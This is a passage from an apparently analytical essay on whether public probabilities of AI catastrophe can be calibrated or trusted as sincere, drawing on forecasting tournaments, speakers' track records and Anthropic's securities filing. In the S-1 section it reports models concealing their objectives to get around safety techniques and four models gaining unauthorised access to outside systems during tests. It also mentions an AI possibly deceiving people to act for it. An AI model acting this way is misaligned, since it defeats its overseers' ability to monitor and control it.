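- Can you put it as "1 in X"? Is it more or less likely than a nuclear war over the same period?
- Which step in the story are you least sure about?

Suppose a researcher first answers "about 10%". After follow-up questions, she might explain that she means AI taking permanent control by 2050, that she puts extinction at only 3%, and that she would accept anything from 4% to 25% for the takeover. Her estimate doesn't assume that anyone builds superintelligence, and she hasn't adjusted it for other people's opinions. She is least sure whether people would notice the danger in time to switch the system off.

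## Whether the numbers can be called calibrated

Public forecasts of AI catastrophe cannot yet be called calibrated or miscalibrated, because checking calibration takes many forecasts with known outcomes, and none of these forecasts has an outcome. Nobody can say whether Joe Carlsmith's 5% or Dario Amodei's 25% is closer to the truth. The only evidence is indirect, from other predictions by the same people and from a large forecasting tournament in 2022.

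### How forecasters measure calibration

Suppose a forecaster has answered several hundred yes-or-no questions with probabilities. To check her calibration, we collect all the questions on which she said about 10% and count how many of those events happened, then do the same for 20%, 30% and so on. We can learn very little from a small group. If she gives 10% to ten independent events, and each really has a 10% chance of happening, there is still a 35% chance that none of them happens.

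Forecasts can be checked for calibration even if the events don't resemble one another. *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), an essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of Samotsvety, a team of leading forecasters who predict one-off events such as whether a president will be impeached. Each event happens once or not at all, but the team has made enough forecasts for anyone to check them as a group. So the fact that an AI catastrophe would be unique doesn't by itself rule out a calibration check. The larger problem is that nobody has a set of resolved forecasts about anything like it.

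Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated and no help in deciding when to carry an umbrella. Forecasting tournaments therefore usually rank people by the Brier score, as *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) explains. It rewards calibration and also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones:

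Brier score = mean of (p − x)²

Here p is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect score is 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% to an event that happens, 30% to one that doesn't, and 10% to one that does. Her score is:

(0.04 + 0.09 + 0.81) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.31

This is worse than saying 50% every time, almost entirely because of the third forecast. Over hundreds of questions, a few mistakes like that would matter much less.

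Tournament organisers also take care to write questions whose answers nobody will dispute. Amodei's 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" would be hard to score even if we waited long enough, because people could disagree about whether it had happened.

### Why a safe decade settles almost nothing

Evan Hubinger's forecast has a clear event and a deadline, but nobody will be left to score it if AI has killed everyone by September 2036. If AI hasn't, a forecast of 10% gets a Brier score of 0.01, a forecast of 1% gets 0.0001, and a forecast of zero gets a perfect 0. The lowest forecast therefore gets the best score in the only case anyone can score, however large the danger really was.

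It makes more sense to ask how surprising a safe decade would be to each forecaster. Someone who gave catastrophe a 10% chance expected safety with a probability of 0.90, and someone who gave it 1% expected safety with a probability of 0.99. The likelihood ratio, which is the factor by which Bayes' rule changes the odds between them, is:

0.90 ÷ 0.99 ≈ 0.91

If we had trusted the two forecasters equally at the start, one safe decade would move our odds from 50–50 to about 52–48 in favor of the forecaster who said 1%. We would need 31 safe decades in a row to be 95% confident in that forecaster, assuming both repeated the same forecast each decade.

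Higher estimates are easier to test. If Alex Turner's one in three and a forecast of 1% started at even odds, a safe decade would shift the odds to about 40 to 60. The same decade would leave even odds between 1% and the 0.01% attributed to Yann LeCun at almost exactly 50 to 50. Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.9% within a hundred years implies only a one in a thousand chance of a safe century, so a century without catastrophe would come close to refuting it.

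Events before a catastrophe could be more informative. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, imagines an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day (*A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, 2024). One person gives it a 1% chance and another gives it 80%. If it happened, the odds would shift by a factor of 80 in favour of the second person, compared with about 1.1 for a safe decade. That would be good evidence about who understands AI and cyberattacks, but weaker evidence about extinction, because a person can be right about what AI can do and wrong about whether people would stop it.

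### Predictions the speakers have already made

Several of the best-known speakers have made predictions about AI that have since come due.

| Speaker and date | Prediction | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists "within five years", or perhaps ten | 2021, or 2026 | Wrong for 2021; hospitals still train radiologists |
| Yann LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text will never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | None | ChatGPT could explain this about a year later |
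| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong; more than 80% at Anthropic by May 2026 |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI "may" be writing essentially all code in twelve months | March 2026 | Too vague to score |
| Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, October 2025 | OpenAI's goal is an automated research intern | September 2026 | Met |

Amodei made his predictions on 10 March 2025, at an event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He didn't say whose code he meant. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* reported that AI's share of code across the software industry was far below 90% at the deadline. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* therefore applies the easier test of Anthropic's own code. Amodei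 had told an interviewer that autumn that his prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that it held on many teams but "not uniformly". Redwood, an AI safety organisation, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code merged (accepted into a shared codebase) by staff across the company.

Redwood suggests reading Amodei's prediction as a probability of about 65% that AI would be writing 90% of code within six months. That gives him a Brier score of 0.65², or 0.42, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored by saying 50%. But he was much closer than many people had expected. Daring Fireball had marked the twelve-month date in advance, expecting to laugh at the prediction, and its *Claim Chowder* (2026) concluded that AI probably was writing at least 90% of all new code by then. Much of that code was for programs that nobody would otherwise have written. At Anthropic,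 the share of merged production code written by Claude rose from low single digits in February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By that narrower measure, Amodei may still have been wrong eight months after his deadline, but he was right about the direction, and his timing was off by months rather than decades.

Redwood notes that Anthropic has said it expects powerful AI by early 2027. This prediction is closer to the subject of catastrophe and can be checked soon. In his January 2026 essay, Amodei treats such systems as the source of the dangers he describes, so a long delay would be a reason to lower his probability of a catastrophe in the next few years.

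The OpenAI prediction came from a livestream. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes Altman on the intern and on a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, while The Information credits the dates to Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, that it had reached the intern goal. It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, which may be consistent with calling the system an intern.

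Meeting that date shows that OpenAI's leaders understood what their staff could build and put a great deal of money and effort into building it. Forecasts of catastrophe are different because the people who make them are usually trying to prevent one. If Hubinger's colleagues succeed, his forecast will look too high, even if it was reasonable when he made it.

Hinton's mistake is more relevant to estimates of catastrophe. At a conference in Toronto, he said that people should stop training radiologists. He later conceded that he had spoken too broadly and got the timing wrong, though he stood by the direction of his prediction. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists do other work too, and hospitals are slow to change how they operate. Hinton had been too quick to infer AI's effects on the world from its abilities, and his extinction estimates involve the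 same kind of inference, with far less experience to guide it.

LeCun erred in the opposite direction when he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text what happens to an object when someone pushes the table under it. The mistake matters because his confidence that AI won't take over depends partly on his view that present systems understand little about the physical world. It doesn't affect his separate argument that intelligence creates no desire to dominate. In January 2025 he made another bold prediction, still open until 2030, that within five years nobody in their right mind would use today's kind of language model as the central part of an AI system.

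These predictions are too few to establish anyone's calibration, and none came with a probability. They are also the ones people remember, usually because they were striking or embarrassing, so a fair assessment would need a full list of each speaker's predictions, including the unremarkable ones that came true.

Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would be only limited evidence that a speaker's probability of catastrophe is calibrated, because only the first of Carlsmith's six premises is mainly about what AI will be able to do. A speaker who tends to expect AI advances too early should probably lower their estimate for the next ten years, but has much less reason to lower it for the next hundred.

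### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the largest attempt to connect ordinary forecasting skill with estimates of extinction risk. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts in AI, nuclear war, biology or existential risk in general. They made their own forecasts, then worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another.

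The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to pay people for accurate forecasts, so for forecasts beyond 2030 they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what the other participants will say. The hope is that careful people who are looking for the truth will reach similar answers, so that predicting those answers requires looking for the truth too.

Hadshar, writing with the institute, gives these medians for catastrophes caused by AI:

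| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people are left | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' median for extinction by 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters'. Both medians are well below Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for a much shorter period. But the two groups stopped forecasting a month before the release of ChatGPT, and some members would surely give different answers now. In a survey after the tournament, superforecasters who answered raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence would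 arrive by 2070.

The experts may not be typical of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom have worried for years that AI could cause human extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in existential risk.

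Months of argument during the tournament changed few minds. People are normally easier to persuade when new evidence keeps showing that one side is wrong, and there was hardly any such evidence in that time.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, may partly measure how well they know one another, which weakens its apparent support for the less worried. The median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the top-scoring fifth of AI experts, a group of only five people. But the superforecasters outscored the experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, many of whom already knew one another and had discussed forecasts together.

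### Whether the worried forecasters were more accurate

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* (2025) reports that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. The percentages here are the probabilities each group gave to what actually happened.

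| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results aren't independent, because the same rapid improvement in language models produced all of them, so multiplying the ratios to get a factor of about 65 in the experts' favour would overstate the evidence. It is more accurate to count the results as one surprise, which favours the experts by a factor of two to four. That is still much stronger evidence than a safe decade would provide, but it is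 about AI progress rather than extinction.

The experts were less accurate than the superforecasters on some other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than simple rules that either assumed no change or extended recent trends.

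The more worried forecasters were about as accurate on short-run questions as the others. The institute compared each person's accuracy on these questions with their estimates of long-run risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. Track records on short-run questions therefore don't show whose long-run estimates to believe. The result also counts against the popular claims that worried people are bad at forecasting and that the people who understand AI best are the most afraid of it.

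*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. The paper suggests that people look for evidence to confirm what they already think, and do so more freely when a mistake is less likely to embarrass them. That may be right, but someone who sincerely thought in 2022 that dangerous AI was decades away would also have given ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

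The people most and least concerned about AI agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a related finding quoted in a comment on the tournament's announcement. If both sides expect the same things to happen by 2030, checking what happened by then can't show which side is right about 2100. Some questions due that year may help a little. For example, the experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists, and the superforecasters gave 1%.

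### The objection that nothing supports the numbers

Critics of p(doom) argue that no one can tell whose estimate is better. Narayanan and Kapoor make the most careful version of this argument in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster could convince a sceptic and argue that all three fail for extinction by AI.

A forecaster could estimate the risk by counting past cases or by calculating it from a tested theory. No past cases are similar enough to count. Scientists can calculate the risk from asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. Data from nuclear weapons tests then help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nothing similar exists for AI, where the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments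 and companies respond to them.

The remaining way to justify a forecast is to point to the forecaster's track record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that skill at predicting elections might not carry over to AI, and the tournament results support this. They also argue that track records can hide enormous mistakes about rare events. In their example, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which forecaster is better. This is because the two forecasters differ on only one event in a hundred, and the mistake worsens the score for that event by at most 0.0001.

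The trillion depends on mixing rare events with common ones. Suppose we instead gave the cautious forecaster 1,000 independent events, each with a true probability of one in a million. They would say 1% every time and expect about ten to happen. Almost certainly none would, and if 1% were correct, the chance of that would be only 0.004%. So testing people on enough rare risks can reveal whether they exaggerate them. But this would test their general habits, and wouldn't show whether they exaggerate the risk of AI extinction in particular.

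Two shorter versions of the objection appeared within days of Hubinger's post. In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026) is mainly concerned with how the public hears such numbers. People who hear "10%" from the alignment science lead at a famous company assume it is an expert estimate, as they might with an epidemiologist's figure during an outbreak. Epidemiologists can study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has a record of predicting extinction by AI. Gold doesn't deny that AI poses serious risks, but he thinks researchers should explain how things could go wrong without giving a percentage.

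His point about authority is a good one. Hinton calls his own figure a wild guess, but headlines usually leave that out. Removing the number might not help, though. If Hubinger had written that AI posed a "serious" risk of killing everyone within ten years, readers would still have trusted him because of his job title and would have known less about what he thought.

Shendruk goes further and argues that expert guesses about AI are no better than anyone else's, citing doubts expressed in the paper on the 2023 survey of AI researchers about its respondents' accuracy as forecasters. She adds that combining such guesses only turns many baseless numbers into one. The tournament gives some reason to doubt both claims as general rules. The experts easily beat the educated public on questions that have been resolved, and the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical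 individual's forecast. Neither result shows that experts or medians are accurate about extinction. If most participants share a mistake about it, the median will reflect that mistake.

The objection applies equally to low estimates. If there are no past cases, tested theories or track records to support 10%, there are none to support 0.01% either. The objection is a reason to distrust both Hubinger's figure and LeCun's, but it doesn't favor either one.

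### Deciding without a calibrated number

Defenders of these probabilities usually reply that people have to make decisions anyway. A government that rejects a safety rule because the risk seems too small is relying on an estimate of that risk, even if nobody has written it down. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute likewise told Rodriguez and Harris that people who think about complex problems already rely on forecasts, usually implicit ones.

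Hickman applies this to Narayanan and Kapoor themselves. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were "negligible", and say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. She asks how small negligible is, and by how much the risk would increase. In the comments on their newsletter, then called AI Snake Oil, a reader named Aryeh Englander asked how they could be confident that restrictions would make things worse if the uncertainty is so great.

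The two critics came close to giving a number when they discussed Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who had called herself an optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. They replied that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimistic, which implies a limit of around 0.015%. That limit reflects how they use the word "optimist" and is not an estimate of the risk, but it shows how hard it is to discuss the subject without some idea of the size of the probability.

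Numbers also make it easier to find mistakes that would go unnoticed in phrases such as "extremely unlikely" and "very unlikely". In Hickman's cyberattack example, the less worried person starts with a one in a million chance of extinction by AI, gives the attack a 1% chance, and would raise the extinction figure to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because the chance of the attack followed by extinction would be 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times the person's starting figure for extinction.

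This reply shows that credences are useful and often unavoidable, but not that anyone's credence is accurate. Astral Codex Ten compares citing Bengio's 20% to saying that climatologists believe in global warming, since both report what knowledgeable people have concluded. But climatologists largely agree with one another and have made predictions that people could check, whereas Bengio and LeCun have studied the same technology for decades and disagree by a factor of about two thousand. Neither man has a track record of predicting catastrophes that would justify deferring to him over the other.

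Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments limiting what people can do based on a number that nobody can justify to those who lose out. They don't object to people forming such estimates, or to companies using them. Decisions need credences, but the people who lose out have credences too, so that need doesn't settle whose should count. A government that wanted to restrict AI would need to explain why the danger is real and why the restriction would reduce it. Hubinger's 10% could be a reason for officials to pay attention to the subject, but it couldn't replace that explanation.

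Some decisions are the same for a wide range of estimates. The tournament's organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different existential risks. The superforecasters and the experts both gave the largest share to AI, although their median estimates of the chance that it causes extinction were 0.38% and 3% respectively. A choice like that can be made without knowing which group is better calibrated. A long pause in AI development would be far more expensive, and whether it was worth the cost could easily depend on which group was right.

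## Whether the speakers mean what they say

Jacob Coxon claimed that AI developers fear their own technology and added, "This is not a marketing stunt," though many people thought it was. Speakers may sincerely believe a probability even if nobody can check its calibration. Nobody can observe a belief directly, so the evidence has to be indirect, such as what speakers say in private and what they have given up for their views.

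### Reasons to exaggerate or play down the risk

The most common suspicion is that warnings of catastrophe are advertising. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026) argues that companies with record valuations need to be selling a record-breaking technology, and that nothing sounds more powerful than one that could end humanity. If AI can do that, he writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". In *Anthropic CEO Warns That the AI Tech He’s Creating Could Ravage Human…*, Tangermann similarly says of Dario Amodei's January essay that the industry hopes to sell itself as the remedy for a danger it helped to create. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused Anthropic of "doom marketing".

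Serazio thinks the warnings help to sell AI, "intentional or not", and that the risks may also be real. He doesn't accuse anyone of lying. This is the easiest version of the charge to defend, but it leaves open whether the speakers are sincere, since someone can profit from a warning and still believe it.

Axios reports that some critics suspect a political motive, believing that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that would benefit them as the dominant companies. One way to check is to look at which rules a speaker asks for. Compulsory safety testing would cost a huge company relatively little and might ruin a start-up. A ban on making models more capable, which Coxon suggested, would hurt the leading companies most, so a wish to benefit them would not easily explain that suggestion.

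Anthropic's record on regulation is disputed. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes accusations that the company opposed independent agencies and whistleblower protections while claiming to support robust oversight. If the accusations are accurate, Anthropic was not using fear of extinction to get the strictest rules it could. It might still have wanted weak rules that suited it, and lobbying against oversight it claimed to support would be evidence of insincerity.

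Executives also have reasons to play down the risk. A high number may frighten customers and investors, and it gives regulators a reason to step in. If AI later injures people, the victims' lawyers can quote the number to show that the company knew about the danger. Declining to give a figure, as Sam Altman does, avoids most of these problems.

In 2026, Altman and Amodei ran rival companies that both planned to sell shares to the public. Yet Amodei had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%, while Altman called the odds of extinction "very low". Financial incentives alone therefore don't explain what either man said. A critic can explain any answer after hearing it by attributing every high number to marketing and every low one to legal caution. To test these explanations, the critic would have to say in advance which motive applies to which speaker.

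A number can also show that someone belongs to a group. In *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, Nathan Hamiel (2026) describes Coxon as "huffing the fumes" of his workplace. The insult implies, plausibly, that people who spend years among worried colleagues start to worry too. Among AI researchers, 10% may be a socially comfortable answer because it sounds serious without sounding hysterical.

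Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, describes how such beliefs spread through an information cascade, in which people see that many others hold a view and copy it instead of relying on their own judgement. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described a related process, the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Lichtenberg stresses that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one.

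Group pressure can make someone insincere, as when they say 10% to fit in while privately believing 1%. It can also change what they believe. Someone who has absorbed the 10% from colleagues means it, but their statement adds little evidence to what the colleagues have already said.

### Academics' interests

The charge that warnings about AI are marketing applies less to academics, because most of them have no AI product to sell. They can still benefit from sounding worried, through research grants, book sales and invitations to speak. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and needs donors who share his concern. Roman Yampolskiy has written books about uncontrollable AI.

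Yann LeCun has an interest in sounding calm about the risk of AI catastrophe. His company, AMI Labs, is building an alternative to today's language models, and investors have more reason to fund it if they share his low opinion of those models. He was also calm about the risk at Meta, which had its own reasons to oppose strict regulation. So he didn't invent the view for AMI Labs, but he has expressed it for years while working in the industry.

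Fear of lawsuits matters much less to a professor than to a chief executive, but group pressure probably matters as much to both, and it can push stated estimates up or down. A young researcher whose department treats extinction as science fiction has a reason to keep quiet about a p(doom) of 20%, just as one at a safety organisation has a reason not to admit to 0.1%. Geoffrey Hinton's 10–20% is unusual because he has openly said that he lowered it to allow for other people's opinions.

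The idea's history is some evidence that it didn't originate as marketing. David Krueger, an AI researcher, told Canadian parliamentarians that the concern goes back decades and that it is "demonstrably false" to call it a corporate stunt, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate to promote their products. Altman also published his blog post about the threat from superhuman AI ten months before OpenAI launched. But someone can hold a belief for honest reasons and later find it commercially useful, so an early statement is better evidence that the speaker believed it then than that their latest figure is sincere.

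### Whether the September 2026 warnings were marketing

Hubinger published his estimate about ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading. Axios reported that many people saw the post as either a communications disaster or a calculated use of fear to promote the company.

The State of AI takes the second explanation seriously, since talk of doom has been good for Anthropic, but finds a problem with it. US securities law restricts what companies may communicate before selling shares, so a company planning a stunt would be taking a legal risk by having a senior employee announce that it had no plan for controlling superintelligence.

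Courts sometimes accept second-hand testimony about a statement that went against the speaker's own interest, because people rarely say damaging things about themselves unless they believe them. Hubinger's remark that nobody at Anthropic had a plan partly fits this description, since it reflected badly on his own work. Anthropic's official response was more reassuring. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that the company pointed to its testing of dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow development.

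The political mood also made the warnings risky for the companies. Axios described the labs as "in full panic" about public hostility even before the posts appeared. Lichtenberg cites a poll in which 64% of respondents opposed building data centres rapidly, and a count in which local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026. Warnings that AI might kill everyone were unlikely to reduce this hostility. But a marketing campaign could have been aimed at investors and business customers, who may have been more impressed than frightened. The evidence makes a coordinated stunt unlikely, but it does not show that every participant was free of commercial motives.

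Bryan Cantrill, an engineer whose company builds computers, makes a different criticism in *The contagion of fear* (Cantrill, 2026). He confesses that as a student he ran into a university computer lab and falsely announced that a virus was spreading. People panicked, switched off their machines and lost work, and some refused to believe him when he admitted it was a prank. He concludes that because the public has to trust experts on technology, experts have a duty not to abuse that trust by spreading fear without evidence.

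Cantrill thinks Coxon probably caught the fear from someone else, calling him "more vector than index case". He doesn't claim that Coxon was pretending, as Cantrill himself had been in the computer lab. He warns that as fear spreads, the number of frightened experts starts to look like evidence. He wrongly attributes the estimate of more than 10% to Coxon as well as Hubinger, although Coxon gave no probability.

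His main argument against the estimate is that engineering takes more than intelligence. AI can act in the physical world only through equipment that people build and control, and he sees no sign that robots will replace those people within a decade. The usual reply is that an AI system could get people to act for it by persuading, paying or deceiving them. This dispute is about whether Hubinger's estimate is too high, not whether he believes it. A sincere expert can still be irresponsible if they frighten millions of people without good grounds.

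Cal Newport recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months away from runaway self-improvement. The engineer may well have meant it, but was wrong.

### Public and private words

Coxon also claimed that many executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press to "sound sensible", and that he had heard the same people express fear in private. If he is right, the marketing theory is wrong about the direction of the distortion, because a person who exaggerates to sell a product should sound more worried in public than in private.

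Coxon named nobody and gave no examples, so the claim depends on his word and on how well he knew the people involved. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) quotes a sceptical reply from the political scientist Ian Bremmer, who was surprised that Coxon had reached such a definite conclusion "after six weeks on the job". Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined. If Bremmer meant only the time at Anthropic, and was right, Coxon had little opportunity to learn what that company's executives say in private.

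Some support comes from Axios, whose reporters spoke to dozens of people inside the two companies over several months and found them "increasingly spooked". But people who speak to reporters anonymously may still want to influence the coverage, so these conversations were not as private as a chat between colleagues.

Emails released in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI come closer to showing what the company's founders believed. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and that the answer was "almost definitely not". He thought it would therefore be good if someone other than Google developed it first. In September 2017, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, two other OpenAI founders, told Musk and Altman that one goal of the company was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship".

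These emails are consistent with what OpenAI's leaders have said in public. Altman, for example, was still warning in September 2026 that somebody could use AI to seize power. The emails count against the idea that the founders made up their concern for an audience of customers. However, they contain no probability of extinction, and Altman was writing to a wealthy potential backer who was known to fear AI, which gave him a reason to sound worried.

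### Anthropic's securities filing

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic published its S-1, the prospectus that companies must file before selling shares to the American public. It contains the most formal statement about extinction that a frontier lab has made. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as reporting concerns "both within our organization" and among outsiders that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards.

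The sentence is more cautious than most headlines about it. Anthropic reports that people have raised a concern but does not say that it shares the concern, and it gives no probability or date. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that existential risk appears briefly and "only in the passive voice". He thinks the company plays down the danger considerably.

This seems mild compared with Amodei's interviews. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that he warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. Amodei and the company's lawyers may hold the same beliefs but word them differently for different audiences. Still, the contrast fits Coxon's claim that people soften their words when it matters commercially.

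Other passages are much more direct. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic says its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline" as a result. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) adds that the company disclosed that four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. These admissions support Hubinger's statement that the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment.

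US law requires companies selling shares to disclose important risks. Investors can sue if a company leaves one out, and listing it gives the company some protection. The warnings are therefore partly a legal protection, so the whole list should not be read as a statement against interest, even though Anthropic was trying to sell shares. Their length, 93 of 335 pages by Ortutay's count, reflects the lawyers' caution as well as the company's worry. Mills finds 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's.

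Before the document came out, The State of AI predicted that lawyers would recast extinction as ordinary business problems, such as lawsuits and reputational damage. The prediction was mostly right. Ortutay quotes a warning that a serious accident involving any company's AI could cause a public backlash and "adversely affect our business". The document kept the phrase about existential risk, but most of it is about what could happen to Anthropic rather than to everyone else.

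The warnings didn't deter investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on the first day, according to DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026). Some investors may not have believed the warnings, and others may have read them as proof of how powerful the technology is. Even an investor who took extinction seriously had little financial reason to avoid the shares, because extinction would make every other investment worthless too. Disclosing a risk of extinction is therefore unusually unlikely to lower a company's share price, and a warning that customers might leave could well have lowered Anthropic's more.

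### What speakers have given up

People tend to believe a statement more when the speaker stands to lose something by making it. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, wrote that he would "burn my equity to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of getting out of the situation alive. He expected many colleagues to feel the same, and insisted that they were scared, not marketing. Zeteo, which reproduces the post, asks whether they would really give up their equity once the share sale brought in billions.

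Thomas had not given up his shares. He described a trade that nobody can offer him, so he lost nothing by posting about it, except perhaps some goodwill at work. The trade would be generous if he meant it. US government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $13 million, so a one-percentage-point improvement in one person's chance of survival is worth about $130,000. Someone who would pay millions for that improvement must value their own life unusually highly or also care about other people's lives.

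The post also doesn't show how likely he thinks extinction is. Someone who puts the risk at 50% and someone who puts it at 5% could both want to reduce it by one percentage point, and the benefit would be the same. The post is therefore better evidence that he fears extinction than of any particular p(doom).

When Coxon resigned, he gave up his salary and presumably any shares he had not yet earned. How much he lost is unclear, and public attention may have made up for part of it. Daniel Kokotajlo's case is better documented. When he left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, expecting this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let former employees keep their shares, but he could not have known that when he refused. His refusal is strong evidence that he was sincere about the danger, and somewhat weaker evidence that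 he believed his exact figure of 70%.

Hinton's departure from Google, partly to speak out about AI, is harder to judge. He was 75 and had other reasons to retire, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a mid-career researcher would have. More importantly, leaving removed a reason to be careful with his words, and he began giving percentages only after he left.

That change fits the theory that employees soften their public statements, but Hinton's beliefs were changing at the same time. Lichtenberg reports that Hinton had recently concluded that general AI might arrive much sooner than he had thought, so he may have become more worried as well as more open.

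Companies' sacrifices are less impressive. Anthropic's safety policy originally implied that it would pause development if its safety measures fell behind. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces how the company loosened this commitment in stages, each at a higher valuation. The policy had always allowed changes if competitors refused to make similar promises, so Anthropic wasn't necessarily breaking its word. But a commitment that a company can drop when it becomes expensive is weak evidence of what its leaders believe.

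Altman has made a similar promise, telling Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to investors if he needed to pause or stop development. The promise requires no sacrifice until he acts on it. He also called OpenAI's share sale "ill-timed" because of the safety concerns and said it would not happen before 2027. Delaying the sale is a real sacrifice, though there may have been business reasons for it too.

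### Why someone might believe it and keep building

One objection to taking lab leaders at their word is that anyone who thought their work had a 10% chance of killing everyone would stop doing it. The usual reply is that others would build the technology anyway, perhaps less carefully. Krueger gives a version of this reply in his testimony. He describes chief executives who think they are a few years from building something that scares them, and who want somebody to defuse the race but generally don't believe that is possible.

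In an invented example, Anthropic's leaders might think the probability of catastrophe is 25% if the company continues and 27% if it closes. They could sincerely hold a p(doom) of 25% and keep working with a clear conscience, because they would believe that closing would increase the risk.

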